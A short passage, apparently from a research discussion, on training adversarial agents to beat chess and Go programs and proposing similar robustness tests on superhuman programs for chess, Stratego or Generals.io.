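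Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary to win whole games of chess. It learned to beat a version of their program trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. The team doubts that greater ability made the later versions robust, because the adversary started from random play and never beat them, so it had no wins to learn from. The chess program was also far from superhuman, since its network alone could not beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, another chess program.

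Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in Go by starting with weak opponents. A similar attack on a superhuman program for chess, Stratego or Generals.io would test the generalization much more directly than another comparison with image classifiers. It should be fairly easy to try in Generals.io, because Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs more than 40 million game turns per second on one GPU.
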